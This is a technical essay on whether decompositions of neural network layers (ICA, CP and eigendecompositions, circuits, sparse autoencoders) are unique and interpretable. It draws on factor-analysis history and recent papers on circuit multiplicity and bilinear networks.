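Different explanations can fit the same data. Suppose an activation takes the values u and v equally often. In one explanation, two concepts are equally common, and one always produces u while the other always produces v. In another, concept A occurs three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept B occurs the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict u and v half of the time each. But when v appears, only one concept could have produced it under the first explanation, while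 A and B are equally likely under the second.

Their intersection theorem describes which rival explanations remain once a researcher has made assumptions. The concepts in an explanation that fits can be recoded in many ways, for example by rotating them or swapping their order. Under certain technical conditions, a recoding leads to a rival explanation only if it meets two requirements. The new concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about how concepts are distributed. The assumptions must also allow a change in how concepts produce activations that offsets the recoding, so that the activations stay the same. If all the recodings that meet both requirements are harmless, such as a change of order, the concepts are identifiable.

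Linear ICA is a small example. Suppose two concepts generate the activations through a linear map that loses no information.

- The linear map allows any invertible linear recoding, so the concepts can be mixed in any proportion.
- If the concepts are also independent and have a variance of one, only rotations and reflections remain. These can still mix the concepts if both follow a normal distribution, because the cloud of points is then round and looks the same from every angle.
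- If at most one of the concepts follows a normal distribution, only changes of order and sign remain.

The last assumption, independence, helps when, for example, two concepts are each spread evenly over an interval, so that the points fill a square. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, a point with the largest possible value on one new axis is at a corner of the square, so its value on the other must be zero. The new coordinates are therefore dependent, and the independence assumption excludes them.

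The theorem's conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Standard ICA programs always return uncorrelated components. If the true concepts are correlated, as language and topic may well be in a collection of web pages, the components cannot all be the true concepts, even if the program finds the same ones every time. Squires and Ravikumar list as an open problem the case where no allowed explanation fits the data. This may be the usual case for trained networks.

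### Is uniqueness necessary?

We can name a feature even if it isn't unique. Harshman discusses Thurstone's measurements of boxes, such as the area of a side or the length of a diagonal. Thurstone's analysis produced length, width and depth, but mixtures of the three would have fitted the data just as well. Harshman thought the choice between them was a matter of convenience, but anyone can say what width is and predict it for a new box. Uniqueness starts to matter when the same name has to apply to another researcher's factors, or to a second copy of the network.

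A unique decomposition doesn't guarantee interpretable features. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes many failures of interpretability research to explanations that the evidence does not uniquely determine, but adds that a correct explanation can still be too complex to give people any insight.

The argument that uniqueness is necessary is strongest when the goal is to find the factors that generated the data. If two decompositions fit equally well but disagree, the fit gives no reason to think that either has found those factors. A method without a unique answer might still find them by luck, and other evidence can help. For example, the effects of brain damage could decide between two accounts of intelligence that fit the same test scores. The uniqueness then has to come from the evidence as a whole rather than from the decomposition.

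A decomposition can support some claims without being unique as a whole. Koopmans and Reiersol point out that some characteristics may be the same in every structure that fits. For example, every decomposition of M into uncorrelated factors contains at least one factor that affects both tests, because otherwise their covariance would be zero. A psychologist can therefore claim that the tests share an influence without knowing which decomposition is right.

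A feature that the network uses need not be unique. Suppose a layer's only output is x1² + x2². This equals u² + v², where u = (x1 + x2)/√2 and v = (x1 − x2)/√2. Removing x1 lowers the output by x1², and removing u lowers it by u², as each description predicts. Both pairs pass this removal test, so it cannot show which pair is the correct one. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports the same problem with explanations of network behaviour, where many incompatible explanations satisfied strict causal criteria. It also considers the reply that this may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network.

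That reply is reasonable only if people use the explanation just for the behaviour they tested it on. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that success on a test task supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations that would also pass the test but fail on the real goal. For example, suppose the layer also has the output 2x1² + 3x2², which nobody examined. In terms of u and v, this output is 2.5u² + 2.5v² − uv. Removing u lowers it by 2.5u² − uv, which depends on v as well, so u and v no longer act separately. Removing x1 still lowers the output by 2x1², which depends on x1 alone.

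## The view that no single decomposition is the right one

Some researchers think it doesn't matter whether an explanation is unique, as long as it lets people predict and control a network as well as they need to. On this view, different decompositions may suit different purposes. For example, someone studying a single output of a bilinear layer may prefer the eigenvectors of that output's slice, even if the layer as a whole has a unique CP decomposition.

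Philosophers call this kind of position pragmatist. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) summarizes it as the claim that no explanation is ideal in every context, because the context determines what an explanation has to achieve. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved in this direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to work whose progress they measure on proxy tasks, which stand in for the problems they want to solve.

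### Thurstone's circle and Harshman's reply

Louis Thurstone, who devised simple structure, made the argument in 1947, in a passage that Harshman quotes. He thought that scientists choose parameters because they are easy to understand and use, and that looking for a unique set is "an illusory hunt for absolutes". His example was a circle on a graph, which people usually describe by its radius and the two coordinates of its centre. These numbers suit most problems, but where they would be awkward, one would choose others.

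For instance, the circle with centre (3, 4) and radius 5 consists of the points where (x − 3)² + (y − 4)² = 25. Multiplying this out gives x² + y² − 6x − 8y + 0 = 0, so the numbers −6, −8 and 0 describe the same circle, and neither description is the true one. The centre and radius are more convenient for drawing the circle. With the other three numbers, you can see at once that it passes through the origin, because the last one is zero. They are also easier to work out from three points on the circle, because the equations for them are linear.

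The most useful description of Thurstone's boxes also depends on the task. A person fitting a box onto a shelf needs its depth, but a person tying string around the base needs only the sum of length and width, a mixture that would also have fitted his data.

Harshman accepted this view for measurements of boxes, because no hidden influence produces them, but he thought it failed where the factors are causes. His example was the activity of animals on a seashore, which the tide and daylight may both influence. Two mixtures, tide plus daylight and tide minus daylight, could describe the same records equally well. But if someone moved the animals to a tank with a constant water level and switched the lights on and off, daylight would change and tide would not, while both mixtures would always change by equal and opposite amounts. That would be odd if the mixtures were the real influences.

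Like the rival accounts of intelligence, then, the two descriptions are not equivalent as explanations. Harshman allowed that explanations can differ in terminology or detail and still be essentially the same. But he thought this was much less likely for two sets of factors in factor analysis, because the measured variables fix the vocabulary and each set implies a definite relation between every factor and every variable.

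Each layer of a neural network computes its activations from those of earlier layers, so a network has causes inside it, and Harshman's reply should apply to networks better than to boxes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go further in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a network's internal computation is a unique explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers' explanations should match its intermediate steps as well as its outputs. Even if this is right, researchers may not be able to tell when they have found that explanation.

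### How many explanations one small network allows

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether researchers' criteria for explaining a network pick out a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A full explanation says which algorithm the network uses and where each step takes place. Researchers may look for either one first.

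One strategy is to first locate a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that reproduces the behaviour without the rest of the network, and then work out what its neurons compute. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to assign each neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that agreed with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 complete assignments per circuit.

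The other strategy starts with an algorithm, such as "(A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B)", and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Researchers test a candidate neuron by copying its activation from one run of the network into another. For example, on the inputs 1 and 1, the step NOT (A AND B) gives 0, and so does the whole algorithm. On the inputs 1 and 0, the step gives 1. If a neuron carries this step, copying its activation from the second run into the first should change the output from 0 to 1. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and 159 ways of locating them in the network passed all such tests, including some for each algorithm.

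In total, 45,702 explanations of one tiny network passed, and Méloux and colleagues judged most of them incompatible with each other. Some of them probably differ less than this suggests. For one circuit in a similar network, the researchers list all 24 interpretations, two of which differ only in one neuron. That neuron takes its input from a NAND neuron (0 only if both inputs are 1) and a NOR neuron (1 only if both inputs are 0). In one interpretation it computes the OR of the two, and in the other it copies the NAND neuron. These functions would give different outputs only if NAND were 0 and NOR were 1, which no input can produce.

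Two algorithms that passed in that network also place their steps in the same neurons and differ only in which activations count as 1. These pairs are closer to Thurstone's two descriptions of a circle than to rival theories. Other differences are more substantial, such as when two different neurons in the same network each passed as the location of A OR B.

The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts with algorithms. These medians leave out networks in which a search found nothing, and the circuit figures are lower bounds because Méloux and colleagues counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one location for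 an algorithm.

The number of explanations fell as networks of a fixed size learned more logic gates at once, up to four. Beyond four gates, there was no clear change. This is similar to the two-slice example, where a second output rules out factors that fit the first one.

Changes to training had less effect. Training to a very low error slightly reduced the number of algorithms that passed, but not the number of locations for each. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations per circuit increased so much that the total rose from 107,000 to 285,000. Even untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate had several explanations.

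These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may differ. They also tried one larger network, which told handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses to having many incompatible explanations, including the pragmatic one that prediction and control are enough. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that altering a direction in a network may activate normally dormant pathways and so produce an explanation that misdescribes the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that their explanation still predicted and controlled the network. But Méloux and colleagues think incompatible explanations are a problem if people want interpretability to give them understanding.

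Researchers could also make the criteria stricter. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node justifies dismissing a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test. It may also be impossible to single out one explanation. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics start from different basic quantities but make identical predictions.

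### Ranking explanations by faithfulness and length

A pragmatist still needs a way to rank explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and preferring the shortest explanation that reaches it, which need not be unique. An explanation is faithful, in their strict sense, if a person could use it to reconstruct what each part of the network computes, up to some tolerance.

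They measure length in bits and divide it into two terms. The representation cost is the number of bits needed to write down the network's parts and how they connect. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to concepts that people understand.

Their worked example is a classifier that turns 64 inputs into scores for two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each component or connection in a diagram of the classifier. A single table of 4 × 64 weights takes 2,096 bits. A second version takes 1,824 bits by sending half of the inputs through four intermediate values, which feed both the animal scores and the colour scores. The colour scores do not need the intermediate values, so a third version removes the connection between them and takes 1,744 bits. This version also separates the two tasks, which makes the classifier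 easier to explain.

Their parsimony criterion applies to rewrites of this kind, which represent the network in fewer bits without changing what it computes. A rewrite meets the criterion if, and only if, it saves at least as many bits of representation as it adds in interpretation, so that the total does not rise. The last rewrite in the example meets it, because it saves 80 bits and does not make the parts harder to interpret. If the new parts had needed 100 more bits of interpretation, the total would have risen by 20 bits.

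The criterion follows from adding the two costs, and it is hard to apply directly because the interpretation cost depends on the person. Gauderis and colleagues therefore prove that if the code for writing down networks never makes a version with a shorter representation harder to interpret, then every rewrite that shortens the representation meets the criterion, and researchers can safely minimise the representation cost alone. But whether a given code has this property is an empirical question about people, and it is close to the original question of which decompositions are interpretable. Gauderis and colleagues point out that the simple code in the example does not have the property.

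Preferring short explanations may not settle the choice between decompositions either. A network can compute x1² + x2² with two neurons that square x1 and x2, which have input weights 1, 0, 0 and 1, or with a rotated pair, which has weights of about 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and −0.71. At 8 bits per weight, both pairs take 32 bits. If the code counts only nonzero weights, the first pair takes half as many bits as the rotated pair, but the rotated pair would be shorter if someone wrote the inputs in rotated coordinates. So the preference for one pair comes partly from the code. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says that how to measure an explanation's simplicity is an open question.

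### Networks without discrete features

All of these methods assume that a network has separate parts that a good explanation could list. Lewis Smith questions this assumption in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He considers it well supported that networks represent some or many features as directions in activation space, which he calls the weak hypothesis. He thinks the strong hypothesis, that they represent all or nearly all features this way, is probably false.

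One of Smith's reasons is that concepts do not come in natural units. "Dog" could be treated as a single concept or as a compound of breeds, so it is unclear whether a network should have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that do sparse coding with a learned dictionary of directions. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes by combining one of three colours with one of three shapes. Smith points out that an SAE with too many dictionary entries could learn nine directions, one per coloured shape, instead of six. Each input would then need one active entry instead of two. Choosing the dictionary with the fewest active entries per input would therefore give nine directions, while choosing the smallest dictionary would give six.

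He also argues that some parts of a computation may have no meaning outside it. For example, a program that repeats a step may use a variable to count the repetitions. The variable has a clear role, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so a researcher who only looks at which inputs activate it would struggle to interpret it.

His most general argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly. A chess player may picture the board, but choosing a move from the picture is much the same problem as choosing one from the board. At some point the explanation has to end in a process that simply behaves in the right way. A network might therefore follow the rule for moving a knight through many circuits and heuristics, without any feature for the rule.

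If Smith is right, the uniqueness of a decomposition is weaker evidence that its features are interpretable than it seems. A bilinear layer's tensor has a CP decomposition whether or not the network stores its knowledge in separate pieces, and that decomposition may well be unique. Its factors would then correctly describe the layer's arithmetic without being the units in which the network stores its knowledge. But Smith's argument only shows that this is possible. How much of a network's knowledge is tacit is an empirical question, and Smith expects methods that look for features to remain useful for finding particular ones.

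### Does it matter which explanation people use to alter a network?

The two descriptions of the circle give the same points, but the effect of changing one number depends on the description. Moving the centre from (3, 4) to (5, 4) shifts the circle to the right. Changing −6 to −10 in the other description moves the centre to the same place, but also increases the radius from 5 to about 6.4. Keeping the radius at 5 also requires changing the last number from 0 to 16. Either description can be used to make any alteration, because anyone can translate between them. Two explanations of a network are equivalent in this way only if, after translation, they agree on the effect of every alteration.

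Two explanations of the same neurons can agree about the effect of one alteration and disagree about another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B as it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The selected neurons may hold the answer to each question, or they may supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs for all the questions. Both explanations predict this result.

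Only the first explanation predicts that replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital will affect the answer. Yavuz tried this and found almost no effect. Someone who relied on the first explanation to change what the model says about one country would probably fail, even though the explanation had passed a reasonable test.

In other cases the choice matters less. Yavuz also used questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from him to Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from the question about the main character usually made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. Where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do the same in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B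 and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Someone who only wants to change that answer can use either subset. However, the groups had much weaker effects on other questions.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found stronger evidence that rival explanations can be interchangeable. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a task of copying a word from earlier in a sequence. The circuits had different connections depending on how common the words were, but they worked on each other's inputs. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word-frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests could detect differences, as they did in small networks that had learned two separate rules. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits produced by different defensible analysis choices were not functionally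 interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to check interchangeability for each task and method.

Predicting a network's outputs well is not enough to guide edits to it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones. It swapped activations between runs to find the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer with a success rate above 90%. This set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. An edit to two units that works in one of the first ten would therefore be unreliable in the other twenty, even though all 30 give the same outputs.

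*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) says a key virtue of mechanistic explanations is that they help us intervene, because knowing which components are responsible for a behaviour shows how to change it. A pragmatist who wants this control across many inputs and kinds of edit therefore has the same reason as Harshman to look for experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results.

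## Whether the unique factors of a network layer are more than its neurons

Harshman needed a decomposition because he didn't know which influences lay behind his vowel recordings. The weights of a bilinear layer, however, already form a sum of rank-one terms, one for each hidden neuron, so a researcher who decomposes them should first check whether the resulting terms differ from the neurons.

### An exact decomposition returns the neurons

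Let w_h and v_h be the two vectors along which hidden neuron h reads the input x, and p_h the vector along which it writes the product to the output. With R neurons, the tensor of the trained weights is

B = Σ_h p_h ⊗ w_h ⊗ v_h, with h running from 1 to R,

where ⊗ is the outer product. Suppose these vectors satisfy Kruskal's condition, so that the three k-ranks add up to at least 2R + 2. By Kruskal's theorem, only one sum of R rank-one terms then equals B, and no shorter sum does. But the sum over neurons is such a sum. A program that decomposes B exactly into the fewest terms must therefore return w_h, v_h and p_h for every neuron, in some order and with some scaling.

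If the layer has d inputs, d outputs and R ≥ d neurons, and the weights are generic, each k-rank is d. Kruskal's condition becomes 3d ≥ 2R + 2, or R ≤ (3d − 2)/2. For d = 512, the condition holds for up to 767 neurons. Layers in language models usually have more. For example, Pearce and colleagues trained a small language model with d = 512 and 2,048 neurons in each bilinear layer.

Kruskal's condition fails for such a layer, but the factors may still be unique because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. The tensor has about 134 million entries, and 2,048 rank-one terms have only about 3 million adjustable numbers, so there are far more equations than unknowns. The neurons are one decomposition into 2,048 terms, so if there is only one such decomposition, it consists of the neurons.

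This argument does not depend on what the layer has learned. Random weights satisfy Kruskal's condition with probability one if R is small enough, so an untrained layer has unique factors too.

If a neuron is polysemantic, the factor is as well. Suppose x1 measures how strongly an image suggests a cat and x2 how strongly it suggests a car. A layer has two neurons, which square x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. One output adds the two squares and the other subtracts them:

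y1 = (x1 + x2)² + (x1 − x2)² = 2x1² + 2x2²

y2 = (x1 + x2)² − (x1 − x2)² = 4x1x2.

All three k-ranks are 2, so Kruskal's condition holds (6 ≥ 6) and the factors are unique. But each factor responds to both cats and cars. A person would probably prefer to describe this layer with three products, x1², x2² and x1x2, because each has an obvious meaning. The CP decomposition excludes that description because three terms are more than necessary.

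### Fitting fewer terms than there are neurons

An analyst can obtain factors other than the neurons by fitting fewer terms and accepting some error. Suppose one neuron reads and writes along (1, 0), with w, v and p all equal to that vector, and another does the same along (0.6, 0.8). A two-term fit reproduces the tensor exactly and recovers these neurons. The best single term points halfway between them, along (0.89, 0.45), and captures 84% of the tensor's squared size.

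The merged direction may be a better unit than either neuron if both detect slightly different versions of the same shape, but it is a worse unit if one detects cats and the other cars. The fit is 84% in both cases, so it does not distinguish them. The number of terms is therefore an assumption about the layer, and using the wrong number can give misleading results, as using too few factors did in Harshman's test.

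The usual measure of error also introduces an assumption, because it compares the weights of the fitted layer with those of the original without considering which inputs occur in practice. A term that contributes little to the weights may matter a great deal on common inputs. Tarasov and colleagues note that analysts often impose constraints such as non-negativity, orthogonality or sparsity to make the fit more stable and accurate, which changes the model class.

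### The same product as many pairs of squares

So far, the tensor has been that of the trained weights. The function the layer computes determines less, because the input x enters twice and the order of multiplication doesn't matter. A neuron's contribution is the product (w·x)(v·x), and for every number s other than zero,

(w·x)(v·x) = ¼((sw + v/s)·x)² − ¼((sw − v/s)·x)².

If a = w·x and b = v·x, then (sa + b/s)² − (sa − b/s)² = 4ab for every nonzero s.

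For example, let the neuron compute x1x2. With s = 1, the formula gives

x1x2 = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)².

With s = 2, it gives

x1x2 = (x1 + x2/4)² − (x1 − x2/4)².

If x1 = 3 and x2 = 2, the first version computes the product 6 as 6.25 − 0.25, and the second computes it as 12.25 − 6.25. But interpreting the squares as features gives different directions in each version. The directions in the first, (1, 1) and (1, −1), are perpendicular, while those in the second, (4, 1) and (4, −1), are only 28 degrees apart. As s increases further, both directions approach (1, 0).

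An eigendecomposition avoids this ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions. The vectors sw + v/s and sw − v/s are perpendicular only when s² is the length of v divided by the length of w. For x1x2, both lengths are 1, so s = 1. The decomposition is unique by convention, like the perpendicular decomposition of the covariance table M. The convention is useful for finding the input of a given length that makes the product largest, which is the top eigenvector. But that doesn't make x1 + x2 the natural unit for a network or a person. If x1 and x2 measure cats and cars, the product x1x2 is easier to name than (x1 + x2)² or (x1 − x2)².

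An extra output made the factors unique in the example with the slices I and diag(2, 3), but it can't do so here. Both squares come from one neuron, so they reach every output in the same proportion, +1 to −1. Rhodes described this case, in which two terms have proportional columns in one factor matrix. The function may still determine the plane that contains w and v, but not which pair of squares to use within it.

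Dictionaries of quadratic features show a similar pattern. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to rebuild the pairwise products of a language model's activations. Dictionaries that differed only in how strongly training favoured sparse activity agreed on 15–50% of their individual features, but the spaces those features spanned agreed by more than 90% when the sparsity settings were similar. Dooms and colleagues concluded that, among decompositions with similar reconstruction error, it matters less which one is true than which one people can interpret. Their result is consistent with the pragmatic view, but it doesn't rule out a true decomposition, because the sparsity setting may have been wrong in some runs.

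### What the function of a polynomial network determines

The ambiguity between products and squares disappears if every neuron has only one input vector. Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, studied networks of this kind, in which each neuron takes the dot product of its input vector with the layer's input and raises the result to a power r. When r = 2, the layer is a bilinear layer with W = V. They describe identifiability as "a key property for ensuring interpretability".

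Their running example has three inputs, two squaring neurons and two outputs:

y = p1(w1·x)² + p2(w2·x)².

The function determines the weights, apart from order and scale, if p1 is not proportional to p2 and w1 is not proportional to w2, which is Kruskal's condition again.

For a network with d0 inputs, d1 neurons and d2 outputs, Usevich and colleagues prove that typical weights are unique if

r ≥ (2d1 − min(d1, d2)) / (min(d0, d1) − 1).

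With squaring neurons and 512 inputs and outputs, this allows up to 767 neurons, the same number as before. A network with a single output needs r to be at least 3, because a quadratic output, such as x1² + x2², has the rotation problem. A cubic output, such as x1³ + x2³, does not, because it has three input indices.

The paper's main result, the localization theorem, extends this to deep networks. It treats each pair of successive weight matrices as a separate two-layer network, but replaces its number of inputs with the smallest width of any layer up to that point. If all of these small networks are identifiable, so is the deep one. This holds for any squaring network that has at least two outputs and whose layers never get wider. A network that narrows and then widens can also be identifiable, within limits. If its narrowest layer has 10 neurons, the basic condition allows later squaring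 layers of up to 18 neurons, and a stronger theorem allows up to 45. More than 55 squaring neurons on 10 inputs can never be identifiable, because 10 inputs have only 55 distinct pairwise products, including squares.

For deep networks, "identifiable" has a weaker meaning here than it has had so far. Usevich and colleagues prove that, for typical weights, only finitely many other weight settings compute the same function, apart from changes of order and scale. There may still be more than one. They conjecture that typical weights are fully unique, but they also give an exception in which every two-layer part is unique and the whole network is not. The network's outputs are

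(x1² + x2²)² and (x1² − x2²)².

One version squares x1 and x2 in its first layer. Its next layer squares the sum and the difference of the results, which gives the two outputs, (x1² + x2²)² and (x1² − x2²)². Another version squares x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 in its first layer. Half the sum of these squares is x1² + x2², and half their difference is 2x1x2. The next layer squares both. The first result is the first output, and subtracting the second result from it gives the second output. The two networks have the same layer widths and agree on every input, but their first layers contain different features. The exception needs special weights, although training could well produce them.

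The result also depends on the widths of the layers. Adding one neuron to a hidden layer without changing the function makes the number of solutions infinite. Usevich and colleagues do not settle whether two identifiable networks with different widths can compute the same function.

Even where full uniqueness holds, the theorem only implies that the network's function determines its neurons. This requires that no two neurons in a layer have proportional input weights and that every neuron has at least one nonzero output weight. In a two-layer network, these conditions are also sufficient if r is high enough. Polysemantic neurons can easily satisfy them. Identifiability therefore means there is only one set of neurons to interpret, but it gives no reason to expect each neuron to have one meaning.

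### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

Pearce and colleagues took a different route and decomposed the layer's function for one output at a time. Suppose the output of interest is the score for the digit 5. The layer computes this score as xᵀQx, where Q is a symmetric matrix that combines the weights of all the neurons. Its eigendecomposition rewrites the score as

Σ_i λ_i (u_i·x)²,

where the u_i are perpendicular eigenvectors and the λ_i are their eigenvalues. The eigenvectors are unique if the eigenvalues differ, and each can mix many neurons. So they can be more than the neurons, at the price of the perpendicularity convention and of having to choose an output first.

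They tested this on small networks with one bilinear layer that classified handwritten digits or images of clothing. Few eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two leading positive eigenvectors detected the top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The leading negative eigenvectors were harder to interpret but tended to respond to shapes that a 5 lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, so the others hardly mattered for the task.

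The leading eigenvectors were also consistent across five training runs. The top eigenvectors for the same digit had an average cosine similarity of 0.8–0.9, where 1 means the same direction, and the similarity was generally higher for larger networks. Since Q depends only on the layer's function, this is evidence that the runs learned similar functions. As with principal components, this consistency doesn't show that perpendicular directions are the right ones.

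The effect of regularisation (here, adding random noise to the inputs during training) is more informative about uniqueness. In networks trained without noise, the top eigenvectors concentrated on a few pixels near the edge of the image. With noise, they looked like digits. Uniqueness can't explain this difference, because the eigendecomposition is equally unique for both networks. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, compared networks trained without regularisation to networks trained with both noise and a penalty on large weights. They performed equally well, but the regularised networks had cleaner eigenvectors. The interpretability of the unique decomposition therefore depends partly on which of many equally accurate networks one decomposes.

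The networks really did use the edge pixels, so they were not an error of the method. Pearce and colleagues showed this by building masks, patterns that they added to the images to cause mistakes. For each mask, they used only the weights to calculate a pattern that would activate one of a digit's ten leading positive eigenvectors but not the other nine. Masks that changed only pixels rarely active in the data still made a network trained without noise misclassify images as the intended digit more often than random patterns did. Someone who expected features to look like strokes might have dismissed these eigenvectors, although they correctly described the network's behaviour.

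Masks for the networks trained with noise also worked better than randomly rearranged versions of the same masks. This is good evidence that the network uses the eigenvector directions. But the mask test has the same weakness as the removal test for x1² + x2², because other sets of directions that span the same space would probably give effective masks too.

The best test of whether eigenvectors find a true cause used a rule the researchers knew. Stephen Casper had set a challenge in which people worked out how a network labelled handwritten digits. The correct label was "true" if an image was similar to one picture of a 1, or to the negative of that picture, and "false" otherwise. Earlier solvers had needed the training data and a hint. Pearce and colleagues' method does not work on the original architecture, so they trained a bilinear network on the same rule and decomposed the difference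 between its two outputs.

One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the rest were close to zero. The eigenvector for the large eigenvalue showed the target picture, with positive values where the 1 had ink and negative values elsewhere. The square of an image's dot product with this eigenvector is high if the image matches either the picture or its negative, as the rule requires. Two eigenvectors with smaller eigenvalues seemed to fit chance patterns in the training data, and they disappeared with more regularisation.

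In this case, the eigenvector could be named, matched the true rule and was the main thing the network used. But the conditions were favourable. The rule had almost exactly the form that an eigendecomposition assumes, a single squared reading, so requiring orthogonality had little effect. This resembles the mixtures of fluorescent chemicals, where the factors are meaningful because the model is right.

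Eigenvectors are harder to interpret when several patterns share one output. In the earlier paper, the positive and negative parts of one eigenvector for the digit 1 showed 1s with different slants. The eigenvector's reading of an image is squared, so it is large if the image matches either slant. The paper predicts that if each digit appeared in only one quarter of the image, a single eigenvector would probably combine patterns for all four quarters. Eigenvectors must also be perpendicular, which can split one feature across several of them.

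These networks had a single bilinear layer. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) extended the use of perpendicular directions to a network with three bilinear layers that recognised photographed house numbers. Removing about 70% of the network's internal dimensions did not reduce its accuracy, and its main features included edge detectors and rough outlines of digits. Decomposing the layers separately missed some of this structure. About 90% of the size of the interactions in the first two layers involved a constant input, so these layers mostly added features instead of multiplying them. These findings are a reason not to treat the unique factors of one layer as the units of the whole network.

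### Eigenvectors in language models

For language models, Pearce and colleagues took the output directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a layer's output has no predefined meaningful directions like the ten digits. Their eigenvectors therefore depended on features learned from data as well as on the weights.

Their main example, which they say they chose by hand, is a feature that responds to negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. It activated when a negation occurred together with a word that has negative sentiment. The feature's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66.

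A single product produces this pattern. If n measures negation and m measures negative sentiment along perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of nm are n + m and n − m, with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign. When only one of the two is present, the squares cancel, and when both are present, the positive square is larger. The circuit is easiest to describe as "negation and negative sentiment", which refers to the product. The eigenvectors give a correct way to calculate that product, but each one mixes the two concepts.

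Pearce and colleagues then checked how well a few eigenvectors could approximate the activity of SAE features in three language models. On inputs where a feature was active, the correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector, and for most features it was above 0.75 with two. This suggests that most features need only a few directions, which would make them easier to study. But the result depended on the SAE's training time. In one experiment, training 16 times longer raised the mean correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while the SAE's reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15.

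A good approximation with two eigenvectors also doesn't show that either has one meaning. Pearce and colleagues say that "there are no guarantees the eigenvectors will be monosemantic" (respond to only one thing). They expect orthogonality to be a greater problem when a feature needs many eigenvectors. In the earlier paper, the strongest positive eigenvector for predicting "swim" responded both to phrases such as "love to" and to putting on clothes, because "swim" is also the start of "swimsuit". Both fit a context about a pool, but they are different reasons to predict the same word.

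### How often single neurons can be named

If the unique factors of a layer's weights are its neurons, whether they are interpretable is an empirical question about neurons. For several years, most researchers thought neurons were hard to interpret. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) compared neurons in an image classifier with directions found by clustering its activations. They scored each neuron and direction by how similar its most activating images were to one another, after checking the similarity measure against human judgments. The directions scored higher than the neurons.

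More recent work on language models is more favourable to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that explained how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, as in "the parents are". About 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, which made neurons as efficient as SAE features. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, where the contributions of all neurons are already mixed. Measuring the neurons before this mixing made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better estimate of each neuron's influence closed the rest of the gap with SAE features. This is strong evidence that the network uses neurons sparsely on this task, but weaker evidence that people can name what those neurons represent.

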